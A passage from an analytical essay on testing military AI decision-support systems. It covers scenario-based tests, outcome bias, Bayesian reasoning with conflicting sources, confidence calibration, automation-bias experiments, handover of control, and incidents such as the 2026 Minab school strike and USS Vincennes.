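- **Attack:** A cyberattack disables the system while one operator is managing 30 vehicles.
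- **Flawed data sets:** A voice-analysis tool misjudges how well women and minorities cope with a heavy workload, and they lose the chance to become operators.
- **Different outcomes:** The system takes tasks away from a tired operator but not from an alert one, and the tired operator's missions go worse.
- **Personnel advancement:** An eye tracker mistakes an operator's medical condition for inattention, and the operator misses a promotion.

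The flawed-data and promotion scenarios are about careers rather than combat, but both follow from a decision to monitor operators for signs of overload. In the first, developers trained the voice tool mostly on white men who were native English speakers, and Defence discovers the pattern only after several years. In the second, the operator has nystagmus, or involuntary eye movement, and nobody realises it is affecting the score. The same errors could matter during a mission, because the system might take work away from someone who was coping well.

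Gaetjens and colleagues advised defence leaders to set rules on accountability for decisions made by or with AI, review the training of operators and commanders, and adopt a policy on data. They urged developers to consider whether the fastest or most accurate algorithm is always best, since a less efficient algorithm that reasons more like people do may be more useful to a decision-maker. They recommended a glossary and the rating described above for future users of the method. They could not examine existing policies thoroughly, so Defence may already have filled some of the gaps they identified.

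One person working full-time carried out the whole project between 16 November 2020 and 14 February 2021. All six specialists advised on the scenarios, and two of them also co-wrote the report. Kate Devitt, one of the report's co-authors, had been the lead author of the method it was testing, so its favourable assessment of the method is not independent.

Testing the scenarios was outside the project's scope, so nobody ran them, although Gaetjens and colleagues suggested using some to train operators. As written, the scenarios show that a problem is conceivable, but not how often it would arise or how operators would respond.

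### Turning a story into a test

In a story, the writer decides what the operator does. In a test, a real operator decides, so the writer has to fix everything else beforehand. The table does this for an invented version of the harbour mission:

| What to fix | Harbour example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A hazy dusk; one operator with three drones and four routine tasks; a boat 2.4 km from the pier, approaching at 10 knots |
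| Injected difficulty | An intelligence report describes the boat as armed; a drone's camera then shows a fishing boat; the system recommends the label "hostile" |
| What each person can see | The operator sees both sources, but must open the data history to learn that the report is four hours old; the commander sees only the map and hears what the operator reports |
| Permitted actions | Accept or reject the label; mark the boat "unknown"; send a second drone; consult the commander |
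| Clock | About eight minutes until the boat reaches the pier; a second drone needs three |
| Pass criteria | The operator checks both sources, tells the commander that they conflict within two minutes, and leaves the label to the commander |

The pass criteria come from the earlier allocation of decisions, under which an operator may label a boat but must refer the decision to the commander when sources conflict. Without that allocation, the testers would have to decide after the run what the operator should have done.

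Small changes to the time available can change what a scenario tests. At 10 knots a boat covers about 300 metres a minute. If it starts 600 metres from the pier, the operator has two minutes and a second drone cannot arrive in time. The testers would learn how the operator handles a doubt that nobody can resolve, and they would need different pass criteria.

The system needs its own pass criteria. In this example, it should display both sources together and record when the operator opened each one. If the camera image never appeared, the run counts as a system failure, whatever the operator did.

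Context matters as much as timing. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a small change in context can greatly alter the moral assessment of an action. They list important factors, including whether civilians are present, the enemy's tactics, uncertainty about the surroundings and whether the action is lethal. In the harbour, testers could put passengers on the deck in one version and replace the possible strike with a warning signal in another. They should change one factor at a time so they can tell which one altered the operator's behaviour.

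A run should also continue past the first decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark that puts language models through simulated military operations, uses multi-turn scenarios because earlier research suggested that single-turn tests cannot detect risks that emerge over time. In the harbour test, a later camera image could contradict the commander's label. The testers would then see whether anyone corrects the label or the system keeps basing recommendations on the mistake.

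### Ethics cards and worked use cases

British defence researchers have produced a set of cards to prompt discussion in project teams. One card, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, is about software that would recommend decisions to commanders and free up staff officers. The team uses it to work through five questions: what the system is for, where the ethical assessment started, what it found, what the team did about it, and how the team will manage the risks in the longer term.

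The card's worst case is a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements, which causes excessive casualties and misses its military objective. According to the card, the commander might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of its data. That is a plausible prediction about human behaviour, and a team could test it by giving two groups of commanders the same recommendation, with the warning included for only one group. The best case, in which the AI is too sophisticated to make such errors, contains nothing to test. The card is not presented as a replacement for the risk assessment that British policy requires.

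*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives more technical detail. It comes from HENSOLDT, which makes military sensors, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. Its three use cases are surveillance from a submarine, the protection of a military camp and reconnaissance in an inhabited area. Each combines a story with a technical account and the ethical principles that apply, and sketches show the screens the user would see.

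In the submarine case, the software warns the user that it has low confidence in whether a boat is military or civilian. A heatmap, an overlay marking the parts of the image that influenced the result, shows that a harpoon made "military" more likely. The user can then recognise the boat as a fishing boat. The sketches nearly specify what each person can see, which the Australian scenarios mostly leave open. But this case was written so that the explanation works. A fair test would also include a boat that is classified wrongly even though the heatmap looks convincing.

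### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to replace discussion with measurements of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for different approaches under its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

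One of the contractors is the software company Kitware. Duality AI (2025), which makes the Falcon simulator, announced that it was working with Kitware's team. Staff from both companies helped to write *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a test framework that uses Falcon, so the framework is probably a product of the programme. The paper describes how the framework turns one written scenario into thousands of tests.

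A language model first converts the text into settings for the simulator. The writer can include ranges, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. Other software then varies conditions like the weather, GPS quality and the number of bystanders. The drone's software flies each version while the simulator logs what it detects and decides. Diller and colleagues broke five principles of responsible AI into 135 items that a computer can measure. In one example, the drone passes a vehicle-detection item if it detects the vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.35 in at least half of the frames where the vehicle is in view.

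The framework also gives each item a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on its easiest condition. A flight in thick fog at midday therefore counts as easy, because the light is good. This is deliberately cautious, so that a drone does not get credit for a hard test when only part of it was hard.

The overall score is more awkward. For each run, it is the lowest difficulty among the items the drone passed, reported with the share of items passed. Diller and colleagues give an example with three items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30, with 100 per cent passed. If it fails the easiest item in the next run, its score rises to 50, with 67 per cent passed. Its average over both runs is 40, while a drone that passed everything twice would average 30. Ranking these two drones by score alone would therefore put the worse one higher.

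More seriously, much of the "ethical difficulty" in these examples is difficulty in detecting objects. Rain makes a vehicle harder to find, but it doesn't create a conflict between protecting troops and sparing civilians. The demonstration drone only searches for objects and reports them, and no human operator takes part. For a command system, the useful parts of REBAR are the written ranges, the automatic logs and the thresholds set in advance. Testers would still have to add the operator and commander.

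The University of New South Wales, which also holds an ASIMOV contract, has worked on the related problem of simulations that may have to compare far more options than a person could judge one by one. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* that people choose the ethical measures, software decides how much weight each one gets, and people then pick from a short list of options. They assume that someone has already found good measures, which is much of the difficulty.

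Their principle is to give more weight to measures that help distinguish between options. By their own account, casualties would therefore count for less if they stayed high in every scenario. But if every option kills many people, a commander should ask whether to attack at all.

The first of the paper's three formulas also seems to contradict this principle. It calculates how much a measure varies under each option, converts those figures into shares and bases the measure's weight on the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. With two options, a measure with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1, and a measure with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.47. The first measure would receive about 68 per cent of the weight, although by the paper's reasoning it should count for less because it varies equally under both options. A team that uses automatic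 weighting should at least set its limits on civilian harm by hand.

### Risks that nobody imagined

With all these methods, people find only the risks they can imagine. For example, a simulator that can generate 10,000 foggy evenings will not generate a lost chat message unless someone has made message failure one of its settings.

One remedy is to involve people with different experience. The developers of Athena AI, an Australian tool that warns operators about people and objects they may not target, started from scenarios by a former military legal officer. Academics, defence scientists and industry then reviewed the scenarios, according to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a paper that shares its main title with the workshop report. The team used the scenarios to design the screen and set the software's rules. Later workshops produced a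 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. It also revisits its list of ethical risks at every project milestone. *From AI ethics principles to practices* goes further by proposing an independent ethics board with members from several fields.

This should help, but there is little evidence that it does. Roberson and colleagues, some of whom helped build Athena AI, do not report how many risks the outside reviewers added. Outsiders can also share the insiders' assumptions, especially if the project team chooses them.

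Records of real problems are a better safeguard, because they don't depend on anyone's imagination. A scenario writer would probably not have invented the disagreement between Narrative and Authority Pathway that arose in the 2018 exercise. Teams can also let operators use a prototype freely and turn every surprise into a new scenario. They can then take an accident that nobody had in mind while writing and check whether the scenarios would have exposed its cause. For the Uber crash in Tempe, for instance, a team could ask whether any of its scenarios would reveal that someone had switched off a safety function.

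None of this makes the list complete. Gaetjens and colleagues considered it practically impossible to test every interaction between AIM's parts. A failed scenario is good evidence of a fault, but a full set of passes covers only the dangers somebody thought to include.

### Sound decisions with bad endings

The other objection is that people may judge the decisions in a scenario by their results. All seven Australian scenarios involve a bad result or a choice with no good option. In the conflicting-information scenario, command uses non-lethal force because children may be inside, and its own troops suffer casualties. A trainee could easily conclude that the caution was wrong, although it may have been reasonable given what command knew.

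Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of risky medical decisions. The students rated the same decision as worse when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts. Writing about military AI, Devitt and colleagues similarly note that a decision under uncertainty can end badly even if the process was defensible and the operators acted appropriately. They add that people may never examine a decision that turned out well. An operator who labels a boat hostile without looking at the camera has made a bad decision, even if the boat turns out to be armed.

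Written pass criteria help as long as they describe what people should do with the information they have. The harbour criteria don't depend on whether the boat is really armed, so testers can run two versions that are identical until the decision, one with a fishing crew and one with armed men, and apply the same criteria to both. Graders should see a recording that stops before the ending.

Results still matter, because operators who correctly follow poor criteria can cause repeated disasters. But a single bad result is weak evidence of a fault in the criteria or the operator. Suppose nine in ten boats with this mix of evidence are harmless. Holding fire will then be the wrong choice in about one run in ten, even for an operator who does everything right. If it is wrong in half the runs, the testers should question the nine-in-ten estimate or the procedure before they blame the operator.

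## Testing what happens when sources contradict each other

Gaetjens and colleagues wrote a conflicting-information scenario for their imagined successor to AIM. A drone on routine patrol detects suspicious activity in an important building, and command orders its forces to clear the building. The system sends in a ground robot, which meets nobody but finds toys and children's books, and the software classifies the occupants as probably children. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters, though they aren't sure. There were earlier reports of gunfire, and the soldiers have glimpsed adult-sized people moving inside. A car with child seats is parked outside, but it looks old and untouched and may be a decoy.

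The system gives no confidence rating (a probability that its answer is right). Command has little experience with such systems, assumes the classification is reliable and chooses non-lethal force. The operator works through Authority Pathway and releases tear gas from another ground robot. The people who run out are enemy fighters, and the soldiers suffer casualties in the fight that follows.

Commanders have always had to deal with conflicting reports, but Gaetjens and colleagues see a new difficulty in understanding an AI system's conclusion and deciding who answers for it when it is wrong. Here the robot found only objects, and the software inferred who owned them. A commander who hears just "probably children" can easily mistake that inference for a sighting of children.

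### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine uncertain evidence. It starts with the odds before any clues arrive and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is how many times more likely the clue is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose that children and fighters are equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. Toys are three times as likely to turn up if the occupants are children, and what the soldiers saw and heard is four times as likely if they are fighters. Then:

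Odds of children = 1 × 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, or 3 to 4

Probability of children = 3 / (3 + 4) = 43 per cent

These numbers are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own, but they show how much command lost by adopting the machine's answer. The toys alone give a 75 per cent probability of children, which fits "probably children". Adding the soldiers' evidence makes fighters slightly more likely than children.

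If the child seats are another 3-to-1 clue, the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability of children rises to 69 per cent. But this holds only if the seats are independent of the toys, and an enemy who scattered toys to deceive a robot might well have parked the car outside too. If the two always come together, finding the seats adds nothing and the probability stays at 43 per cent. If command learned that both were planted, neither would count, and the soldiers' evidence alone would put the probability at 20 per cent.

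The same objects can therefore support a figure of 20, 43 or 69 per cent, depending on how they got there. Simple fusion software often treats clues as independent because this makes the calculation easier, so an analyst should check what a particular system assumes.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that both children and fighters are in the building. Suppose this has a prior probability of 10 per cent, while "children only" and "fighters only" have 45 per cent each. Suppose also that toys are as likely with both groups inside as with children alone, and that the soldiers' evidence is as likely with both as with fighters alone. The updated probabilities are 31 per cent for children only, 41 per cent for fighters only and 28 per cent for both. The chance that at least one child is inside is then 59 per cent, and the chance that fighters are inside is 69 per cent. Software that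 must choose one label cannot report both of these chances, which are what the commander most needs to know.

### Was non-lethal force still the right choice?

If there is a 43 per cent probability that the occupants are children, the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and the two are not equally bad. Let C be the harm of using lethal force if the occupants are children, and S the harm to the soldiers from holding back if they are fighters. Holding back does less expected harm when 0.43 × C is greater than 0.57 × S, or when C is more than about 1.3 times S. Most people would put C well above that. At 20 per cent, C would have to be more than four times S, which is easier to dispute.

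The law also favours restraint. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. Command's caution was therefore defensible, and condemning it because soldiers were hurt would be outcome bias. But Command's reasoning was poor because it trusted the machine too readily. If the robot had found a discarded helmet and the software's output had been "probably fighters", the same trust could have led to a lethal attack on a family.

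Using tear gas to drive suspected enemy fighters out of a building during a battle would probably violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds Australia and prohibits riot-control agents as a method of warfare. A tool based on the law of armed conflict should stop the operator or at least call for legal advice, and a test could check whether it does.

Command may also have had time to wait. The building was quiet, so the soldiers could have surrounded it, called on the occupants to come out, or sent the robot into more rooms. Testers should therefore include waiting as an option, or they will learn only which of two risky actions people prefer.

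### How fused information goes wrong

Software that fuses several sources often shows the operator a single icon on a map, which hides any disagreement between the sources. Four faults are especially likely to make that icon misleading.

Sources that look separate may share an origin. If a drone detects a weapon and two intelligence reports repeat the detection, the operator appears to have three independent clues. Suppose the odds of a weapon start out even and each clue favours one by 3 to 1. Counting all three would give odds of 27 to 1, or a 96 per cent probability, but the correct probability is still 75 per cent because the reports add no new evidence.

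Data also goes out of date. If one site in a hundred changes its use each year, about 7 per cent of a target list will have changed after seven years, even if every entry was correct at the start. In the harbour mission, where boats move constantly, a four-hour-old report may already be useless.

Provenance, the history of a piece of data, can get lost as people copy and summarise the data. AIM's operator saw the provenance only on request. A system may also give a confidence rating that its past performance does not justify.

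Testers can inject each fault on purpose:

| Fault | How to inject it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared source | Show a drone image on the console and repeat its content in an intelligence report | The system links the two, and the operator counts them once |
| Stale data | Enter a correct record, then change the site; display the record's age in one version and hide it in another | The operator asks for a fresh look before relying on the record |
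| Lost provenance | Deliver the same claim once as a raw sensor log and once as a polished report without sources | The operator asks where the claim came from both times |
| Uncalibrated confidence | Over a long session, attach ratings of 90 per cent to labels that are right 60 per cent of the time | The operator relies on the ratings less as errors accumulate |

Each test run with a fault needs a matching run without it, because an operator who asks for a second look at everything would pass all four tests but be too slow for a real mission.

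### Calibrating a confidence rating

Gaetjens and colleagues recommend that AI systems state their confidence in the advice they give, and call for research into which confidence measures would help and what training people need to interpret them. In their scenario, command would have seen from a rating of 75 per cent that the AI's output was far from certain. But a rating helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90 in every 100 labels rated at 90 per cent are correct.

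An experimental US Air Force targeting system failed this standard badly in 2021. It reported 90 per cent confidence but was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, according to Air Force Times. The general who described the programme said the system had been trained on the wrong data. According to 2024 Pentagon figures in the same article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, but such a large gap between good and bad conditions means that testers should check calibration separately in each condition.

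To check calibration, testers group labels by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. If a calibrated system rates 100 labels at 90 per cent, it should usually get between 84 and 96 right, so getting 70 right would be clear evidence of overconfidence. With only ten labels, getting seven right could easily be bad luck.

A system can pass this check and still mislead people somewhere else. Suppose developers tuned a boat classifier on images in which half the boats were armed, and its 90 per cent rating was accurate for those images. Because the starting odds were even, that rating means the evidence favours the boat being armed by 9 to 1. In a harbour where only one boat in ten is armed, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the same evidence gives a 50 per cent probability that the boat is armed.

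The confidence rating must also apply to the claim that matters to the commander's decision. A 95 per cent rating that an object is a toy may give little indication of whether a child is present. A tester can show one group of commanders "children, 75 per cent" and another "toys, 95 per cent; no people seen", then compare how many in each group ask for more information.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Sources disagree on the death toll. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International reported 156 people killed, including 120 children. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report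 on Iran school strike past November midterms* put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The school's site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school building and the base inside the same compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and there was a separate entrance. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes and recorded them in 2019. But the digital tool the analyst used was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

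That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Its replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office described MIDB in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs", yet the targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists.

The staff who prepared the strike therefore saw only one of the two contradictory sources they had. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a July CNN report that commanders did receive a different warning. The Pentagon's target-development software had flagged records on Iran as overdue for checking, and commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly, according to the report. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. If both accounts are right,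 connecting the databases would have exposed the contradiction but would not have addressed the commanders' decision to set the alerts aside.

Other safeguards were weak too. US doctrine includes target vetting, which reviews the accuracy of the intelligence and any disagreement about what a target is, but commanders may skip it. Central Command, which ran the campaign, checked targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it vetted them, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site.

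### What is known about AI's part in the strike

Several points about AI are reasonably well established. US forces used Maven to generate and rank targets in the campaign, and struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI reduced work that took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision. Several outlets reported that the information about the school was out of date.

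It is unclear whether AI selected the school, moved it up the list or gave anyone a confidence rating for it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind a target list built up over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this compound was neither. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images.

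Both accounts could be partly right. The error may have come from a human-compiled list, while Central Command's staff expected Maven to catch it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* describes that expectation and quotes Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If so, the staff were relying on Palantir for a check it did not think it had agreed to provide. Australia's layered system of control has the same weakness.

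The evidence for stale data is much stronger than the evidence for over-reliance on AI, which comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. By October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. In late November, 72news.ru, a Russian news site citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike.

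Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. If each reviewer worked from the same database entry, their checks were not independent. Suppose a reviewer with fresh images would miss a wrong classification one time in ten. Three independent reviewers would all miss it one time in 1,000, but three reviewers with the same old images might miss it every time.

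The scenarios discussed so far would not expose this fault, because they show both sources to someone. To reproduce what happened at Minab, testers should leave the contradicting note in a tool that the operator can open but is not prompted to use. They could run the test with ten targets and then with several hundred, because the number of targets is part of the hazard. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take one reviewer about 167 hours.

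### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information that would disqualify it. Central Command also added open-source data on where civilians are and began using AI to check what a building is used for, according to a 72news.ru summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The summary mentions dozens of adjustments to Maven, as well as private warnings from defence officials and experts that a repeat remains likely.

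An automatic check of this kind might well have helped in Minab, since the school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. But enemies can edit public data. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that mixing military, commercial and public sources gives adversaries more opportunities to corrupt what an AI system analyses. If a map listing were enough to take a site off the target list, an army could register its barracks as a school. A sensible rule would let public data trigger a human review but not determine its result.

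Reviewers will also face false alarms. Suppose that 20 targets in a list of 1,000 have become civilian sites, and that the new check flags 90 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of the rest. It would produce 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four would be false. Commanders in a hurry could start to dismiss the warnings, as they reportedly dismissed the alerts about old records. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates. To measure these rates, testers could hide known changes in a large target list and record which targets the software flags and what people then do.

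### The report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was wrong. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

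Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The account rests on four unnamed sources, who did not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

Some commentators treat the incident as a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls it an apparent textbook example but notes that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used AI. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, or may have been careless enough to produce a bad report without it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating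 that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

The loss of the claim's provenance explains more of what happened next. Once the claim was in the usual format, officers further along had no obvious reason to treat it differently from a report that specialists had checked. They may not have known that they were relying on a machine, and people cannot correct for automation bias if they don't know automation was involved. Experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* said that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying AI-generated information.

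A modest remedy would be a label that stays attached to every AI-generated claim and links to the original documents. Testers could give two groups of officers the same false report, one with the label and one without, and measure how long each group takes to request the ship's manifest. Testers should also decide in advance how much checking is required before aircraft take off. In the real case, the check came in time, but only after forces had begun to move. By then, stopping was harder and a misunderstanding with China was already possible.

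### USS Vincennes, where the computer was right

People can also ignore correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had been warned about Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had left about seven minutes before it was hit.

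The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship, and one had linked it to a military code. Investigators thought this code probably came from another aircraft at the airport, because the operator had not adjusted the code reader to follow the airliner. They attributed the errors to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to interpret what they saw as one.

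The design of the equipment may have contributed. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller screen and work out whether it was rising. A 1992 thesis by Kristen Dotterway at the Naval Postgraduate School adds another possible cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have read accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

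The crew of the Vincennes needed to rely more on the display and less on one another's announcements, so training them to distrust computers would not have helped. Tests of conflicting information should therefore include runs in which the machine is right. In the harbour mission, a colleague working for the testers could announce that a boat is speeding up while the display shows it slowing down. The operator passes if they check the speed on the display before reporting to the commander.

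### Experiments on deference to AI

Experiments can show how often people defer to a machine by comparing them with people who work without it. In a real incident, nobody knows what the same people would have done without the machine. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually correct, and the instruments, which all the students could see, were always correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid responded to it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

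For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI tended slightly to avoid its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Participants also gave more weight to an adviser described as thoroughly tested, whether human or AI.

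The comparison with a human adviser is the most useful part of this design. People who change their answer after any kind of advice may just be unsure, so only deferring more to the machine than to a human adviser counts as automation bias. The weakness is that the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with no training and nothing at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 558 people in total, designed to make the stakes feel real. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They then watched a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, saw one of them again without its mark, and had to decide whether it was an enemy and whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed,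 participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

The worthless advice had a striking amount of influence, especially as the experimenters had warned participants that the robot could be wrong. But the participants, who were mostly students and people recruited online, had seen each image for less than a second and could not look again, so they had some reason to defer to another observer. An operator in the harbour mission can open the camera feed or send a second drone, so the result may exaggerate how often a trained operator would defer. The experiment is closer to the worst moments of a mission, when the operator has seconds to decide and no other source to check.

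In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, while those who received correct advice scored about 85 per cent. This suggests that a short course is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice. Both groups had AI, so the trial does not show whether doctors would do better without it.

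None of these experiments involved a real command post, where an operator reports to a commander and either can ask the other for a second opinion. Testers can reuse the designs with military operators. In some runs, operators should give their own label before seeing the system's, so that testers can record any change of mind. In others, operators should see the system's label first, as they would on most consoles. Another group should receive identical advice under a human analyst's name, because testers otherwise cannot tell deference to a machine from ordinary uncertainty.

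## Testing the handover of control

In all of those experiments, one person kept the task from start to finish. On a real mission, control of a vehicle can pass from one command post to another, from a person to the software, or from the software back to a person. When one post hands a vehicle to another, they can lose track of the rules that came with it. When software takes over, the operator may not notice what it has changed, and when it hands a vehicle back, the operator may have too little time to catch up. Testers need to test each case separately, because an operator who briefs another post well may still be slow to take over a failing drone from the software.

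*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, counts changes of control among the most mentally demanding events in this work. It warns of two failures. In the first, operators who have stopped following events are "out of the loop" and intervene too late. In the second, called a mode error, the system behaves differently from what the operator expects, such as when an operator is waiting for a drone to request permission but it has already left on patrol.

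### A borrowed drone at a border

In the transfer scenario by Gaetjens and colleagues, two fictional allies, Dragonia and Aldova, are on a joint mission in a third country, close to a border. During the mission, the system assigns a Dragonian drone to Aldova's command post. Under Dragonian law, the drone must still follow Dragonia's rules of engagement. The ground troops then pursue enemy fighters across the border and need the drone overhead to protect them, but Dragonia's rules do not let it operate there. Nobody considered this at the transfer, and it is too late to send another drone. The operator can either break Dragonia's rules or obey them, in which case the allied troops must continue without cover or give up the mission.

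Aldova's post has tactical control of the drone, which is authority to direct the movements and tasks of an assigned force or vehicle, without wider authority over it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that allows a commander to exercise control over part of the activities of "other organisations not normally under their command". Command is broader and includes responsibility and accountability. Aldova's operator can therefore tell the drone where to fly but cannot rewrite Dragonia's rules. The operator can easily forget this limit if a borrowed drone looks and responds on the screen like the others.

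The operator may have more options than the scenario offers. Dragonia's commander could extend the permission by radio. If the rules forbid only flying across the border, the drone could stay on the near side and point its camera across. Testers should allow both, and record how long the operator takes to think of them.

The best time to solve the problem is before the troops reach the border. Suppose they are driving at 30 km/h, and a replacement drone with permission to cross needs 25 minutes to arrive. The troops will cover 12.5 km in that time, so the system has to warn the operator while they are still at least 12.5 km from the border.

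### Conditions that travel with the vehicle

A transfer should include the vehicle's limits as well as its controls. For the borrowed drone, these might be:

| Condition | Border example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | Dragonia's rules apply; the drone may film but not fire | The receiving operator gets an order to fire |
| Area | No flight across the border | The mission drifts towards the border |
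| Expiry | The loan ends at 22:00 by the drone's own clock | Testers cut the radio link at 21:50 |
| Recall | Dragonia's duty commander may take the drone back with five minutes' notice | The recall arrives in the middle of a task |
| Unfinished business | Fuel for 50 minutes; one unidentified truck under watch | Testers ask the new operator what the drone was doing and why |

The expiry has to run on the drone's own clock because a recall message cannot reach a drone that has lost its link. If the drone carries on past 22:00 in the third test, the loan had no real time limit.

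A record of these conditions does not guarantee that anyone has understood them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of briefing that US Army units use to deal with a similar problem. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. Madison and colleagues cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq as an example of what can happen without such briefings. Units relied on radio instead of briefing each other face to face, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake.

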